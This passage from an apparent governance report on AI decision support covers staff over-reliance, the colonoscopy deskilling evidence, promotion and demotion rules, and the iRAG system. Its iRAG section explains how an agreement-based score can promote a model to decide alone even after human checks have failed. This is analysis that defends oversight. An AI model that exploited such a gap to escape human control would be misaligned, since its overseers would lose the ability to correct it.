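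Staff may also accept flags by habit. Suppose they normally accept 10% of wrong flags and the team plants 40 of them in a quarter. The team should expect staff to accept about four. If the acceptance rate hasn't changed, they would accept eight or more only about 4% of the time. Staff may also get into the habit of leaving flags unopened. This gives the model no extra power, but it removes protection that managers may still be counting on.

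When users take the absence of a flag as reassurance, their trust is harder to see. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong.

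Managers can also cause drift by cutting staff because a check exists. The air-traffic rule on capacity guards against this only if someone compares the caseload with what staff could handle unaided.

The table gives a measure and a trigger for each kind of drift. The triggers are examples, and a service should set its own using results from its silent run.

| Drift | Measure | Trigger | First response |
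|---|---|---|---|
| People look before they judge | Agreement of first judgements with planted wrong outputs | Clearly higher than among staff who cannot see the output | Lock the output until the judgement is saved |
| People accept flags by habit | Uptake on planted wrong flags | Eight or more of 40, if four is normal | Send accepted flags to a colleague |
| People ignore flags | Share of flags never opened | Double the share in the first month | Review the threshold and a sample of unopened flags |
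| People rely on the model's silence | Time per first judgement; detection in known cases without a flag | Median time a quarter below the silent run, or lower detection | Hold some sessions without the model |
| Managers cut staff | Cases per person; work left over on days without the model | Any staffing plan that counts on the check | Treat the plan as a change of role |
| People lose skill | Unaided performance on sampled cases | A fall from the level before launch that chance is unlikely to explain | Add unaided practice and retest |

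Nobody has yet shown that such triggers prevent harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends studying override rates and tests of unaided skill as safety indicators, but notes that they still need validation. A trigger also has no effect unless someone is required to respond to it. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies and found monitoring more useful when hospitals had tied it to corrective action. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, found that the technical systems in 44 studies rarely connected warning signals to a responsible person. Each row of the table therefore needs a named person who is responsible for responding.

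### Loss of skill: the colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, which introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used the tool.

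Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients had an examination without AI. However, one difference makes the result more convincing, because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

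Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once examinations with AI were included, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with about 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test the workload explanation.

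A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI tool. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
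|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the trial had a good chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The two results may also be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool.

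A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that it came from one centre and that the tool's developers were on the research team.

In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues describe their finding as hypothesis-generating. They add that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. A service that compares its staff with and without a model could overestimate the model's benefit for the same reason, so it needs a baseline from before staff first saw the output.

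In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work or simulation with the tool off. They argue that doctors who practise one task less may put the effort into another, and that this shift becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool fails or gives misleading output.

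Such measurements need many cases. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. One doctor's rate over 100 examinations has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so a single poor quarter is weak evidence about that doctor's performance.

### Rules for a larger or smaller role

A good silent run does not by itself justify showing the output to staff. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calls for acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure, and a record of unresolved risks for every change of role. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout after the silent phase, with stopping criteria set beforehand. Neither proposal specifies how promotion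 and demotion should differ, and the rules below make promotion slow and demotion quick.

| | Larger role | Smaller role |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The current version meets a preset requirement on new cases, and no drift trigger is active | One trigger, or one serious error with an unknown cause |
| Who decides | The clinical and technical owners, with a reviewer independent of the vendor | Either owner, or the person in charge on the day |
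| Trial period | A fixed time at a few sites, with stopping criteria | None: the change takes effect at once |
| Way back | Staff rehearse the old role before the trial starts | The model has to earn promotion again |

Demoting a model quickly can deprive people of a useful tool if the alarm is false. But leaving it in place while people argue about the evidence is worse if its errors are serious. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) suggest setting hard stop thresholds in advance for high-risk situations. They also recommend measuring the error rate before launch as a baseline for later checks.

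A new version should normally run silently beside the old one first. This can be a burden when suppliers update language models often or a hospital changes its prompts. *Risk-based test framework* cites an argument by Rosenthal and colleagues that a single trial of a frozen model no longer suits such systems, and that updates should happen within a continuing trial. A continuing trial could shorten the silent run for a minor change, provided the team still compares the versions on the same cases.

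### iRAG and the missing comparisons

An October 2026 proposal automates promotion and demotion. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, describe iRAG, in which a language model answers each case after retrieving similar past decisions. The system has three states:

1. **Silent observer.** The person decides, and the software compares the model's hidden answer with the decision.
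2. **Challenger.** The person still decides first, but sees the model's answer and the past cases behind it if the two disagree.
3. **Decider.** The model's answer takes effect unless the model finds too little evidence and passes the case on.

A score based on past agreement controls the changes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{v} \lambda^{v-k}\delta_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{v} \lambda^{v-k}}$$

Here $v$ is the number of comparisons, and $\delta_k$ is 1 if the model's answer matched the final human decision in comparison $k$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 gives older comparisons less weight. In the experiment, the model became a challenger once the score exceeded 0.70 after at least 30 comparisons, and a decider above 0.80. It returned to silence when the score fell below 0.55.

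Mazzoni and Failla tested iRAG on 2,000 invented customer-support tickets with simulated staff. When product changes had altered the right answer to 40% of the later tickets, 9.5% to 10.5% of final answers were wrong with iRAG, depending on the settings, compared with 17.2% for the simulated staff alone and 14.0% for a simpler system that let the model decide whenever it had enough evidence. When only 10% of the answers had changed, iRAG did no better than the simpler system. The simulated staff accepted a challenge only when it was correct, which real staff cannot do.

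The score measures the model's agreement with people rather than its accuracy, so a model that copies people's mistakes can be promoted. In the challenger state, the software compares the model's answer with the decision the person makes after seeing it. Someone who gives in to every challenge out of habit therefore pushes the score towards 0.80, and the software counts that agreement as evidence that the model can work without human control, even though human control has failed.

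Once the model decides alone, hardly any human decisions remain to compare it with. Its own decisions leave the score unchanged unless a person notices an error and reports it. If the score is 0.80 after 500 equally weighted comparisons, staff would have to report 228 errors before it fell below 0.55. With the fading that Mazzoni and Failla tested, the number would still be about 148. People can take back control at any time, but the score may stay too high to prompt them to do so.

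Mazzoni and Failla recognise the problem and call for periodic review. In their experiment, a simulated chief executive who was always right decided the first 100 tickets of every quarter. Real services have nobody who is always right. Reviewing only at the start of each quarter would also leave an error that began in the second month undetected until the next quarter. Random checks throughout the quarter would find it sooner.

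### A promotion decision with numbers

Suppose an insurer's staff decide 2,000 claims a month, and a model has so far only checked their refusals. Managers propose letting the model approve by itself any claim that scores above a threshold, which would cover about 1,200 claims a month. Staff would still decide the rest, and only they could refuse a claim.

The owners set a requirement before looking at any results: an expert panel must be likely to reject fewer than 3% of the automatic approvals. They expect the true figure to be about 2%. If $p_0$ is the limit and $p_1$ the expected rate, the number of claims the panel has to judge is

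$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}590$$

The 1.645 limits a model with a true rate of 3% to a 5% chance of promotion, and the 0.842 gives a model with a true rate of 2% an 80% chance.

The insurer runs the new function silently for about six weeks and collects 1,600 claims above the threshold. The panel judges them without seeing what the model or the staff decided. The model passes if the panel rejects 36 or fewer. With 40 rejections, the measured rate would be 2.5%, which is below the limit but too close to rule out a true rate above it, so the model would stay in its old role. The insurer could not keep adding claims until the result improved, because repeated attempts make it easier to pass by chance. A pass would also be weak evidence about rare frauds, since by the rule of three a kind that never appeared in the sample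 could still affect 1 in 530 approvals.

Once the model passes, it approves claims for a three-month trial. Customers seldom report being paid by mistake, so the panel judges a random 120 of each month's automatic approvals before payment. If 2% of all automatic approvals were wrong, the panel would reject two or three of the 120. The owners agree to stop the trial if it rejects six or more, which at a 2% error rate would happen by chance in about one month in 30. If the error rate rose to 6%, perhaps because applicants had learned what the model approves, the panel would have a 73% chance of detecting the rise within one month and a 93% chance within two.

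If the trial stops, staff have to take back 1,200 claims a month on top of the 800 they would already be deciding. The insurer therefore has to keep those staff in practice and give up most of the expected saving until the trial ends. If it later cuts their jobs, returning to human decisions will take as long as hiring and training their replacements.
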